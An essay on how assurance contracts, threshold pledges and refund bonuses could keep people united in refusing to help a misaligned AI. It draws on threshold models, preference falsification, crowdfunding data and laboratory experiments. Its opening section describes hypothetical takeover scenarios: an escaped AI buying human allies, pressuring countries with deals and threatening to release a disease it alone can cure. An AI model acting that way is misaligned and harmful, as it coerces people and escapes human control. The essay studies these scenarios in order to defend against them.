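# Assurance contracts and threshold pledges as a defence against defection to a misaligned AI

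## Why people might give in to a likely winner that they would rather resist together

An assurance contract is a promise that binds the people who make it only if enough others make it too. In crowdfunding, for example, backers promise money to a project and pay nothing if the total falls short of the target. A threshold pledge works the same way, except that people promise conduct instead of money, such as refusing a certain kind of work. Economists have mostly studied these contracts as a way to fund things that benefit everybody, including people who don't contribute. A newer question is whether a threshold pledge could hold people together in refusing to help an AI that has turned against human interests and looks likely to win. Little published work addresses this directly, so much of the answer has to come from economic and sociological research on riots, strikes and revolutions.

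It isn't obvious that a misaligned AI would need people's help, or that people who want it to fail might help it anyway, but the question only arises if both are true.

### What a misaligned AI would need people for

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend and would reject. Such an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have reason to seek power over people if their objectives were problematic, because power is useful for so many goals. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. The most extreme concern is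 a full takeover, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) associates with humanity losing control of its future, the disenfranchisement of everyone alive, or extinction.

Until an AI system controls enough robots, however, it needs people to drive vans, sign leases and replace broken servers. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent with a payment card and an account on a gig-work site can hire people for physical tasks, and so make use of abilities such as their sense of smell. Some agents already hire people for harmless errands. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* put the number of job ads on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people, at more than 11,000, though Krook reports that some users call the site a scam. One ad offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention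 noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more.

Krook is mainly concerned with workers who don't know what their task is part of. These workers don't know there is anything to refuse, and a pledge would do little to change that. A pledge would mainly affect people who know, or strongly suspect, whom they are helping.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI risk, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 how an AI that had escaped its makers' control might persuade people to help it knowingly. It could offer to help countries that lag behind in technology catch up, in return for workers and a place to build server farms or robots. Shulman granted that these countries would have trouble trusting the AI, but it could provide some benefits immediately, in a form they could check. It could also tell them, "If you don't do it others may accept the deal." It could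 make threats as well. Shulman imagined it releasing a disease for which it already had the cure, so that only those who surrendered would survive. He thought it plausible that human factions, each looking after itself, would end up doing much of the work of subjugating humanity.

Shulman's historical model is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small foreign force overthrew an empire with an army made up overwhelmingly of local allies. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* concludes from such cases that military takeover is "a diplomatic process", in which every victory brings allies for the next battle and rivals may change sides after a fight or without one. People join the newcomer partly because they expect others to do the same.

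The Spanish conquest of Mexico only partly fits the argument. According to Oxford University Press (2021), the Tlaxcaltecs, who brought tens of thousands of warriors to the Spanish side, had resisted absorption by the Aztec empire for decades before any Spaniard arrived, so they broke no common front by joining Cortés. They spent the rest of the century pressing for semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" while fighting in further Spanish wars of conquest. Shulman says that all the allies were gradually subjugated, which may be right in the long run, but an ally in 1521 could reasonably have expected to gain something. The conquest is therefore decent evidence that a newcomer can win through other people's rivalries, but weaker evidence that helping the newcomer is foolish.

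Refusing to help an AI can work only while it still depends on a fair number of people. In another of Shulman's scenarios, people have already built a largely automated army and industry when the machines stop taking orders. By then the AI needs nobody's help, so refusal does it no harm. Even before that point, an AI that makes its allies stronger needs fewer of them.

While an AI still depends on human work, the threat to withhold that work may carry considerable force. Thompson argues that even an AI too strong to punish, and with no long-term interest in humanity, might find it better to pay people than to rob them, because people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. Thompson writes that "An ASI cannot steal that which does not yet exist," where ASI means artificial superintelligence. But Thompson's basic game has only two players, the AI and "the humans", so it leaves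 open whether a hundred engineers, let alone eight billion people, could act together.

### How one defection leads to the next

Defection here means helping the AI even though the group would do better if everyone refused. A defection cascade is a run of defections in which each one makes the next person more willing to defect.

The standard model of such runs comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It covers choices between two options where the costs and benefits of each depend on how many other people choose it. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person thinks the benefits of joining exceed the costs and acts too.

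Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people in a square, on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. Granovetter warns that one cannot safely infer people's dispositions from what the group did.

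Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If a share r has joined so far, a share F(r) will have joined at the next step, and the process stops when F(r) = r. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for a cascade to reach everyone in a group of N people. For every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L people or fewer. Granovetter's original crowd only just meets this condition, with exactly L + 1 such people for every L, so replacing one person can stop the cascade.

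Granovetter listed strikes among the other uses of the model. Workers watch how many colleagues have committed themselves because striking with only a few others is risky, so teachers without tenure should hold back longer than teachers with it. Applying the model to a misaligned AI is an extrapolation, though it seems a natural one. If "joining" means helping the AI, each new helper makes the AI's victory look more likely and leaves those who refuse more isolated.

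The AI case looks worse than the riot. An AI that needs 40 helpers has them as soon as the person with threshold 39 joins, so the cascade does not have to reach everybody. The AI can also fill a gap in the thresholds cheaply. In the crowd where the cascade stalled after one person, bribing either of the two people with threshold 2 brings the number of helpers to two. The other then joins, followed by the person with threshold 3, and so on through everybody.

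A cascade may cross a gap in people's thresholds even without a bribe. Macy and Evtushenko simulated Granovetter's model with two changes. People who had joined could drop out again, and they became more likely to act as the crowd approached and passed their threshold, but sometimes acted early or held back. At one of the noise levels they used, simulated people departed from Granovetter's strict rule about 3 percent of the time on average. This small amount of randomness made the outcome less sensitive to who was in the crowd. It could also start cascades in groups that otherwise had too few instigators, and such effects grew with the size of the group. These results come from simulations, not observations of real crowds, but they suggest that a lack of defections so far is weak evidence that a large workforce will keep resisting.

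People's public positions may also differ from what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asked why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise nearly everyone at the time. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, for example, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, and in the spring of 1978 even Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. In Kuran's model, a person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public side against the discomfort of hiding a private view. As long as the opposition looks weak, many who dislike the government keep quiet, which makes the government look stronger than it is. In one illustration, support for the opposition falls to zero if people expect it to be below 20 percent and rises to 100 percent if they expect it to be above that, so a small event that shifts expectations can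 set off a very large change.

A group's public behaviour towards a misaligned AI may not show what its members privately think. A workforce that loudly refuses to help may include many people who would help once a few others had. Even after a workforce has started helping, most of its members might stop if they knew how many colleagues also wanted to. Nobody, including the workers themselves, can tell how many people feel this way until something brings their private views into the open.

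Kuran also contrasts his model with an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people change sides as soon as they would benefit, even if they privately think the new cause an abomination. Kuran allows for conscience, which explains why some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk to themselves. In both models, people ignore the effect of their own choice on who wins, because one person in a large society has almost no effect on the outcome. Someone who wants the AI to lose can therefore still benefit from helping it.

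### An illustration with 100 engineers

In this example with invented numbers, an AI needs the help of 40 out of 100 engineers. If 61 or more refuse, at most 39 are left and the AI fails. Otherwise it wins. Each engineer's payoff stands for everything he or she cares about, from income to survival.

| | The refusers block the AI | The AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 0 |
| Help, case A | 90 | 20 |
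| Help, case B | 105 | 20 |

When the AI wins, it gives its helpers a modest reward and the refusers nothing. The two cases differ only in what happens to helpers when the AI loses. In case A they are punished and end up with 90. In case B they keep an advance the AI gave them and end up with 105. In both cases, each engineer gets 100 if all 100 refuse and 20 if all of them help, so every engineer would much prefer that everyone refuse.

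An engineer is not pivotal if her own choice does not settle whether the AI wins. If such an engineer thinks the refusers will block the AI with probability p, refusing is worth 100p to her. In case A, helping is worth 90p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 70p. Refusing is at least as good as helping when 30p ≥ 20, or p ≥ 2/3.

People may therefore help the AI even when they think it will probably fail. For an engineer who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI will be blocked, refusing has an expected value of 60 and helping has an expected value of 62. She helps, even though she hopes the AI will fail. If enough of her colleagues reason the same way, the AI wins.

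Case A has two equilibria in which everyone does the same thing. An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. If everyone refuses, an engineer who switches to helping lowers her payoff from 100 to 90. If everyone helps, an engineer who switches to refusing lowers hers from 20 to 0. Which equilibrium the group reaches depends on what its members expect each other to do, so a few defections can start a cascade. Suppose an engineer puts p at 70 percent and refuses. She then hears that a few colleagues have switched to helping, lowers her estimate to 60 percent, and switches too. The next engineer then hears of one more defection and may lower his own estimate.

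In case B, helping is worth 105p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 85p, to an engineer who is not pivotal. That beats refusing by 20 − 15p. The margin shrinks as she grows more confident in the block, but helping still leaves her 5 points ahead even if she is certain that the AI will fail, so reassurance about the others does not change her answer. The kept advance is also plausible, as it resembles the benefits that Shulman imagined an AI handing over at once to get round people's distrust of its promises.

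The exception is the pivotal engineer. If exactly 60 of the other 99 refuse, she gets 100 points by refusing, which blocks the AI, and 20 by helping, which lets it win. Refusing is then better by 80 points in both case A and case B. Because of this exception, helping in case B is not quite a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do.

The exception changes her best choice only if she thinks it is fairly likely. Suppose she is sure that the block will hold unless the others split exactly 60 to 39. In case B she should refuse only if she puts the chance of that split above 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. If instead she is sure that the AI wins without such a split, the chance has to be above 1 in 5. Both figures are high for one exact headcount. If the other 99 engineers decide independently, each refusing with the same probability, the chance of a 60–39 split never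 gets much above 8 percent. It gets that high only when the contest is otherwise roughly even, and 8 percent is then too low to justify refusing. Helping is better for her at every value of the others' probability of refusing.

Even if all 100 engineers in case B start by refusing, the block can fail. If one quietly takes the advance, the block still holds, and she has 105 while the others have 100. Up to 39 engineers can do this without harming the group. If everyone could see the running count, the defections would stop there, because the block would then need all 61 remaining refusers. But engineers who choose in secret, or all at the same moment, cannot see the count, and if a fortieth takes the advance, the block fails for everyone.

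If an engineer's conscience makes it worth more than 20 points to her never to have helped the AI, she will refuse in both cases, whatever she expects the others to do. If 61 of the 100 engineers were like her, and stayed that way under threats and better offers, nobody would need a pledge. But Kuran's work suggests that nobody can count such people in advance.

### What a remedy would have to do

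In case A the engineers lack assurance. Each is willing to refuse if she is confident enough that at least 60 others will, and a promise that takes effect only when 61 people have made it addresses that doubt. In case B they lack enforcement, because an engineer can willingly sign the promise, see the count pass 61, and still gain 5 points by breaking it. A penalty of 15 points on helpers whenever the AI fails would reduce the 105 to 90 and so turn case B into case A, but somebody would have to find out who helped and impose the penalty. Which case is more realistic probably depends on how easily people could do that. A single workforce might well contain both, with some engineers whose help would be detected and others whose help would not.

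Any remedy therefore has to do three things. It has to get people to sign, when each may prefer to wait and see what the others do. It has to protect them if too few sign, because a failed pledge with names on it is a list of the AI's opponents, and someone on that list could end up with less than the payoff of 0 that an ordinary refuser gets. And it has to keep signers to their word after the threshold is met, while the AI is still making offers. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. If signing and breaking a pledge are both painless, for example, it can fill up quickly and then fall apart just as quickly.

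## The basic assurance contract: nothing is owed unless enough people join

An assurance contract eases people's fear of being among the few who join. It does less to reduce the temptation to leave the work to others, and a pledge drive can still fail simply because everyone expects it to.

### How the contract works, step by step

The organiser announces a deadline and a target, which can be a sum of money or a number of people. People then pledge to pay or act on condition that the total reaches the target in time. If it does, the organiser collects the money, or the signers do what they promised. Otherwise, every pledge lapses.

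The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which opened in 2009, works this way. A creator posts a project with a funding goal and a deadline at most 60 days away, and backers pledge by credit card. Kickstarter charges the cards only if the pledges reach 100 percent of the goal, and then keeps 5 percent (Rholetter, 2020, *Kickstarter*). An organiser also has to decide what happens to any surplus. Pebble, a smartwatch project, asked for $100,000 in 2012 and raised more than $10 million. Kickstarter lets creators keep the extra, but an organiser could also return it or use it to provide more of what people were paying for.

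The idea is older than crowdfunding. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, names Brubaker (1975) as an early advocate of using such contracts to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Tabarrok also credits Sen (1967) with pointing out that people have two separate reasons for not contributing.

### Fear of wasted effort and the wish to free-ride

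Tabarrok separates these reasons with a story about a flood. A river is rising, and a dike 6 feet high will certainly hold it back, while a lower one will do nothing. Each resident chooses whether to help build the dike. The table gives one resident's payoff under three sets of rules, depending on what the others do.

| Rules | The resident's choice | Others don't help | Others help |
|---|---|---|---|
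| No contract | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| | Help | −100 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| | Offer to help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| | Offer to help | 0 | 900 |

Without a contract, staying home is better for the resident in both columns. If the others help, the resident can free-ride, getting the dike and saving 50 points of effort. If the others don't help, staying home avoids losing 100 points on a dike that won't hold.

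Tabarrok shows that the town can flood without any free-riding, simply because residents fear that their effort will be wasted. Suppose no resident would knowingly free-ride, but none of them knows this about the others. A resident who expects the others to stay home will stay home too, because even a conscientious person sees no point in building a third of a dike.

The mayor now asks everyone willing to help to meet at the town hall, and promises that work will start only if enough people come to finish the dike. Residents who volunteer when too few others do now lose 0 instead of 100, because they no longer waste any effort. Free-riding still has a 50-point advantage. Conscience or the neighbours' disapproval might outweigh it, but Tabarrok concludes that purely self-interested residents would still stay home.

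If the mayor instead promises to start only if everyone agrees, the 950 also becomes 0, because nobody can stay home and still be protected by a dike that others built. Offering to help is now never worse than staying home. Everyone agreeing is an equilibrium even among selfish people, since anyone who backed out would lose 900.

In the earlier example of 100 engineers, only the fear of wasted effort deters those in case A, while those in case B are also tempted to free-ride.

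### What Bagnoli and Lipman proved

Tabarrok's residents can only say yes or no, whereas Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people choose how much to give. Their example is a group of neighbours who want a streetlight that costs c. Neighbour i values the light at vᵢ and may offer any sum from nothing up to her entire wealth. A collector buys the light if the offers add up to c or more, and otherwise returns all the money.

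Bagnoli and Lipman proved that this scheme can solve the free-rider problem. If the light is worth more to the neighbours in total than it costs, then in every equilibrium of the kind Bagnoli and Lipman consider, the neighbours get the light, their offers add up to exactly c, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to her. If it is worth less in total than it costs, they don't buy it. Economists call this set of outcomes the core, meaning that no group of neighbours could do better using only its own money. Free-riding fails because the offers only just cover the cost, so anyone who cuts her offer by a dollar loses the light.

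The qualification "of the kind they consider" is important. Suppose that the light costs 1 and that each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, neither gains by changing her offer alone, because she would have to pay the full 1 for a light worth 0.6 to her. So offering nothing is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, but a bad one, because together they value the light at 1.2, which is more than it costs.

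Bagnoli and Lipman exclude it in two steps. They first discard every offer that is never better than some other offer and sometimes worse, such as an offer above 0.6. They then require each neighbour's choice to remain sensible if the other might make a small mistake. Once neither will offer more than 0.6, an offer below 0.4 cannot get the light built, while a larger one might. Both therefore offer at least 0.4, and if the total still falls short, either gains by making up the difference.

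The proof assumes that everyone knows the cost and what the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption. Without it, they expect that people may give too little, because each weighs a smaller payment against a greater risk of getting no light. A small amount of uncertainty, they expect, should do little harm. The proof also assumes that nobody values the light at more than her wealth, and that the only choice is between one light and none. To get the same result with several lights, they needed repeated rounds of contributions and a stricter definition of equilibrium. Li, Liu and Swallow (2014) note in *Assurance Payments for Multi-Unit Public Goods Provision* that earlier laboratory experiments matched the theory less well with several units than with one.

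If workers facing a misaligned AI hide their views as thoroughly as Kuran's work suggests, they would be far from having complete information.

### Why nobody may sign

If work on the dike starts only when everyone agrees, "nobody agrees" is also an equilibrium. When at least two other residents are staying home, a resident's own answer changes nothing, so she has no reason to change it. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria in a town of 25 people, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. (The count includes the 25 patterns with a single holdout, which are not really equilibria because the holdout would gain 900 by joining. Leaving them out still gives more than 33 million.)

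If signing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, only two of these equilibria remain, one in which everyone signs and one in which nobody does. This makes pessimism more dangerous, because a resident who expects the drive to fail now has a reason to stay home. Her absence makes the drive fail, and neighbours who expect her to stay home have the same reason to do so themselves.

The larger the group, the more confident each person must be that any given neighbour will sign. Suppose a resident loses 1 point by making the walk. The walk is worth making if the chance that all the others sign is more than 1 in 900. In a town of 25, a resident who thinks her neighbours decide independently has to believe that each is a little over 75 percent likely to sign. In a town of 1,000, the figure is 99.3 percent.

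Contracts for money have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues give the general condition: a drive gets stuck below its target if the good is worth no more to any one person than the cost minus everyone else's offers. Two neighbours can get past this fairly easily, but when thousands of people would each give a few dollars, almost any total clearly short of the target meets the condition.

Suppose the engineers are offered a pledge to refuse that takes effect if at least 61 of the 100 sign. Signing lowers an engineer's payoff by 1 point, signers keep their word, and if the pledge fails, everyone ends up helping the AI and gets 20 points. In case A, an engineer's signature makes a difference only if exactly 60 others sign. It then raises her payoff from 20 to 100, a gain of 80 points before subtracting the 1 point for signing. If more than 60 others sign, she can refuse alongside them without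 having signed. She therefore gains from signing only if the chance that exactly 60 others sign is above 1 in 80, or 1.25 percent.

If she thinks each colleague will sign with 60 percent probability, that chance is about 8 percent, and she should sign. At 50 percent it falls to 0.9 percent, and at 70 percent to 1.1 percent, so she should not sign in either case. Even a trivial downside to signing can thus deter engineers who expect the pledge to fail and those who expect it to succeed comfortably. In practice, the downside might be far from trivial if the AI could find out who had signed.

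One way to make signing attractive to pessimists is a refund bonus, a payment to signers if the drive fails.

### Requiring everyone, or just enough people

The number of signatures at which the contract takes effect, K, determines how many people can free-ride. If K equals the size of the whole group, every signature is needed, so nobody can benefit without signing. But a single refusal or missed deadline then stops the contract from taking effect. If each of 100 people signs with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the rest, all 100 sign only 37 percent of the time. With a threshold of 95, the contract would take effect more than 99.9 percent of the time.

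A threat to cancel the project unless everyone joins is also hard to believe when fewer people could finish it. If 24 of the town's 25 residents turn up and 24 are enough to finish the dike, the mayor would have to carry out the threat by sending them home and letting the town flood. A resident who doubts that the mayor would do this can stay home and hope to collect 950.

A smaller K lets the contract survive some refusals, but it also lets some people leave the work to others. If 20 of the 25 residents are enough, it is an equilibrium for exactly 20 to sign. Each signer would lose 900 by withdrawing, because the contract would then fail, while the other five benefit from the dike without signing. But there are 53,130 possible groups of 20, and everyone would rather be among the five, so too many people may wait unless there is some way of settling who signs. The table leaves this case out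 because it treats "the others" as a block whose decision one person cannot change.

Tabarrok also considers an organiser who wants to make a profit, doesn't know how much each person values the good, and offers a refund bonus. The organiser does best by setting K slightly above the number of people likely to sign, because each signature is then most likely to be decisive. In one example, where valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the most profitable threshold is about half the group, and the contract fails about half the time. An organiser who cared only about success would choose a lower threshold if the project allowed it, but the lowest useful K is often fixed in advance. A dike has to be 6 feet high, and blocking the AI in the engineers' example takes 61 refusals.

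### How the plain contract has done

Kickstarter provides by far the largest record. It had funded 292,730 projects as of January 2026, with a success rate of 41 percent, according to the updated version of Rholetter's article. Of the 364,448 failed projects counted on Kickstarter's *Stats* page in April 2024, 56,362 had received nothing and another 238,871 had raised no more than 20 percent of their goal, which together make up 81 percent of the failures. Of the projects that got past 20 percent, 79 percent succeeded, and the same counts imply that about 95 percent of those that got past 60 percent did.

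This is roughly the pattern to expect if people join when they think others will. But we would also see it if most failed projects were unappealing or nobody heard of them, and the totals cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Kickstarter is also an easier case than a public good, because backers usually receive something, such as a copy of the product, that they would not get by free-riding. Its record is better evidence about whether people will commit money conditionally than about whether they will do so for something they could get for free.

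List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the refund itself by varying the letters that a university sent to 3,000 households to raise money. Promising to return donations if the campaign missed its goal increased contributions by 20 percent, which fits Bagnoli and Lipman's prediction that a refund helps. Announcing that the university already had 67 percent of the money, instead of 10 percent, increased them nearly sixfold. That may be because the early money made success look likely, though donors could also have taken it as a sign that the cause was a good one.

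*The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999) studied a contract that an electricity company, Niagara Mohawk, offered its customers in New York State. Customers could join a scheme called GreenChoice for an extra $6 a month. If 12,000 joined, they would provide $864,000 in the first year, enough to plant 50,000 trees and fund a landfill gas project that could supply 1,200 homes. If support was still too low after a year, the company would cancel the scheme and refund all payments.

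The researchers tried to telephone 206 randomly chosen households around Buffalo and reached 179. Of the 142 that completed the survey, 29 signed up, or 20.4 percent. The figure falls to 16.2 percent if those who refused or could not finish the survey are counted as a "no". Both figures are far above the 1 percent of customers the scheme needed, and above the sign-up rate of less than 3.3 percent the company got from bill inserts and brochures.

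Much of that difference probably came from the telephone call, since none of the 142 respondents remembered hearing of GreenChoice before. A fairer comparison is a study cited by Rose and colleagues, in which 5.6 to 10 percent of people who knew about a green-power scheme without a threshold joined it. The threshold may explain some of the remaining gap, but the two studies covered different schemes, and the Buffalo survey had no comparison group offered the same scheme without a threshold. Niagara Mohawk ran into financial trouble and suspended GreenChoice before collecting any money, so nobody found out whether it would have reached its target.

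The survey answers suggest that people may like a refund guarantee without it affecting whether they join. About 46 percent of respondents said the money-back guarantee made them more interested, but they were no more likely to join than the rest. About 16 percent said the same about the minimum number of participants, and 27 percent said it made them less interested. Yet those who said the minimum made them more interested were significantly more likely to join, though they may have been keener on the scheme from the start.

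Rose and colleagues also ran a similar contract with 100 students. Each student had $5 and could pay $3 to join. If at least 40 joined, everyone received a return, whether or not they had paid. The basic return ranged from $0.50 to $5.50, and each student knew only their own. Forty-seven joined. Some of them paid $3 for a return of less than $3, while others with larger returns stayed out. In theory, a selfish person contributes because their payment is pivotal, meaning that it decides whether the group reaches the threshold. A student's payment would have been pivotal only if exactly 39 others had joined, and no student gave that number when asked afterwards how many others had joined. The students who joined therefore did so without thinking they were pivotal, and students who put more weight on the group's earnings relative to their own were more likely to join.

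Two smaller green-power schemes with thresholds did reach their targets. In Traverse City, Michigan, 200 customers agreed to pay an average of about $7.58 extra a month for a windmill, and in Fort Collins, Colorado, enough customers signed up at about $10 a month to fund two turbines. Both were local projects that residents could easily hear about. The Traverse City utility went on to collect the money, and about 5 percent of those who had signed up backed out.

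## Refund bonuses: paying people who signed if the threshold is missed

A refund bonus pays the signers of an assurance contract if too few others sign, which gives people who expect the contract to fail a reason to sign it anyway. Tabarrok proposed the idea in 1998. *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, explains it as a Kickstarter contract with refund bonuses.

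### Why signing can be the best choice whatever the others do

Tabarrok describes the contract with three numbers, F, S and K. An organiser offers it to N people. If at least K of them sign, each signer pays S and the organiser supplies a good worth V to everybody, including those who didn't sign. If fewer than K sign, the organiser pays each signer F. One person's payoff depends on how many of the others sign:

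| Others who sign | If she signs | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| K or more | V − S | V |
| Exactly K − 1 | V − S | 0 |
| K − 2 or fewer | F | 0 |

Suppose the contract needs everyone to sign, so K = N. The top row then drops out, because there are only N − 1 other people. In both remaining rows she does better by signing if the good is worth more than its price and the bonus is above zero. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, which is why Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. The bonus can be tiny, as long as it outweighs the time and trouble of signing.

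*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with ten villagers. A builder will pave their street for $90. The paving is worth $15 to each villager, signing takes $1 worth of effort, and the builder promises each signer $2 if anyone refuses to sign. If all ten sign, each pays $9 and gains $5 overall. If anyone refuses, each signer gains $1 overall. A villager who doesn't sign gets nothing, whatever the others do.

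Several readers of the post objected that most real campaigns need only some of the people who would benefit to sign. When K is smaller than N, the top row of the table applies again, and signing is no longer dominant.

A bonus still helps in that case, because it removes the equilibria in which the pledge is certain to fail. Suppose the builder needs only eight villagers, who pay $11.25 each. If five have signed, a sixth gains $1 by joining them, and so does a seventh. The eighth gets the street paved and gains $2.75, so no fixed list of fewer than eight signers is stable. Tabarrok proves that whenever V is greater than S, exactly K people sign in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which each person either definitely signs or definitely doesn't.

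But the villagers may have no way of agreeing on which eight should sign. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each villager signs with the same probability, about 63 percent with these numbers. The threshold of eight is then met only about 23 percent of the time. This is still better than having no bonus, when the only equilibrium in which all the villagers behave alike is the one where nobody signs. An organiser who can't count on unanimity has to allow for the mixed equilibrium. Tabarrok mentions it only in a note, because the organiser in his basic model maximises profit by setting K = N, where it doesn't arise.

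If the organiser can keep non-signers from using the good, the free-riding problem disappears and signing is the dominant strategy at any K. Excluding non-signers may work for a toll bridge, but nobody could limit the benefit of stopping a misaligned AI to the people who signed a pledge.

### A promise that nobody should have to collect on

In the version that requires everyone to sign, all N people do, and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a 1983 model of bank runs by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Depositors rush to withdraw their money because they fear others will get there first. A promise to repay everyone in full removes the reason to rush, so no run happens and the promise costs nothing. In the same way, the offer of a bonus persuades people to sign, so the organiser doesn't have to pay it, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant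 Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok.

Refund bonuses work only if people believe the organiser would pay. Tabarrok assumes that a court would enforce the contract, and says the organiser would pay for the same reason that lotteries pay out prizes after selling tickets.

A tiny bonus may not be enough when people don't know what the good is worth to each other. In Tabarrok's example of evenly spread valuations, the contract succeeds about half the time. In a large group, one signature hardly ever decides the outcome, so signing is close to a bet that pays the bonus F if the contract fails and costs S if it succeeds. At even odds, people accept that bet only if F is about as large as S.

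Success is much more likely if people's valuations are similar. In another example, with 100 people and bell-shaped valuations, Tabarrok finds that the organiser should require all 100 signatures, and he gives the chance of success as over 99 percent. (His own figures imply about 90 percent, if the 1/12 he gives as the variance is really the standard deviation.)

### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

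Tabarrok's signers all pay the same price. In crowdfunding people choose how much to give, and the economist Robertas Zubrickas proposed in 2014 that the bonus should grow with the pledge. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, write his rule like this:

bonus to person i = (xᵢ / X) × B

Here xᵢ is her pledge, X is the total pledged, and B is a fixed sum the organiser sets aside. If B is $60 and the campaign stalls at $200, someone who pledged $30 gets her $30 back plus $9. As long as the total is going to fall short, a person can increase her bonus by pledging a little more, so no total below the target is stable.

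If the bonus fund B is too generous, people will prefer failure. Someone who values the good at vᵢ and pledges xᵢ prefers success only if vᵢ − xᵢ is at least as large as her bonus. When the pledges just reach the target, summing this condition over everyone shows that B can be at most the total value of the good minus the target. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, give the same condition and find that when it holds, the group always funds the good in equilibrium.

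Under this rule a late pledge earns the same bonus as an early one, so people who can watch the total grow wait to see whether others will pay, and then all have to act at the deadline. Damle and colleagues call this a race condition and propose bonus formulas that favour early pledges, for example by giving each contributor an extra share that shrinks with every person who pledged before her.

### What happened in the laboratory

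Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars, worth $6. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. The ten values added up to 600 on average and never to less than 469, so every project was worth funding. Students could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't withdraw a pledge, and their screens showed the running total. In each round they could pledge to two projects, which usually had different bonus rules.

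Some projects offered only a refund. Others added a bonus of 20 percent of the student's pledge, either for pledges made at any time or only for those made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | 20% bonus, any time | 20% bonus, first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached 300 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed campaigns | 86.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Average total at the halfway point | 164 | 165 | 234 |
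| Campaigns in which one person became pivotal | 65.3% | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| Median time when this happened | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus bill, counting successes as zero | none | 21.4 | 12.8 |

Both bonuses clearly raised the success rate. The difference between them was not statistically significant, so the early bonus may not be better at getting projects funded, but it was significantly cheaper.

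The shortfalls suggest that campaigns failed for different reasons. Without a bonus, many stalled early. Students who saw little money pledged at the start were less likely to pledge later. In failed campaigns without a bonus, about 22 percent of students pledged nothing, compared with about 8 percent with either bonus.

Campaigns with the any-time bonus usually came close to the threshold but ran out of time. A student is pivotal if she would gain by paying the whole remaining gap herself. Once a campaign has a pivotal student, it no longer needs several people to act together, because she can close the gap alone. With the any-time bonus, the typical campaign reached this point with ten seconds left, and students who were still waiting for each other could easily miss the deadline. In all three versions, reaching this point ten seconds sooner made success about 8 percent more likely. Students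 pledged later as the rounds went on, and success rates fell.

The bonuses cost the organiser money, although in theory they should be free in equilibrium. Cason and colleagues calculated what an organiser would earn if the project cost 273, leaving a margin of about 10 percent. Average earnings per campaign were 15.4 with no bonus, 3.1 with the any-time bonus and 16.4 with the early bonus. The early bonus roughly paid for itself, while the any-time bonus left the organiser worse off, even though it led to many more projects being funded.

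They also tried five other designs, whose success rates ranged from 48 to 63 percent. A flat bonus of 6 for anyone who pledged at least 30 did best. Halving that bonus to 3 lowered the success rate to 50 percent, and an early bonus of 10 percent instead of 20 had a success rate of 49 percent. Small bonuses seem to help less than the simplest theory predicts.

It's hard to know how far these results carry over to larger groups with more at stake. The students knew the rules, saw the total at every moment and could rely on the experimenter to pay. The mechanism's inventor also helped test it. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found that ordinary refunds made only a small difference in a different game, where almost every group reached the threshold. But contributions in that game earned something even if the group fell short, so people had less reason to fear wasting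 them. Bonuses probably matter most where a failed effort is worthless, as with a dike that is too low.

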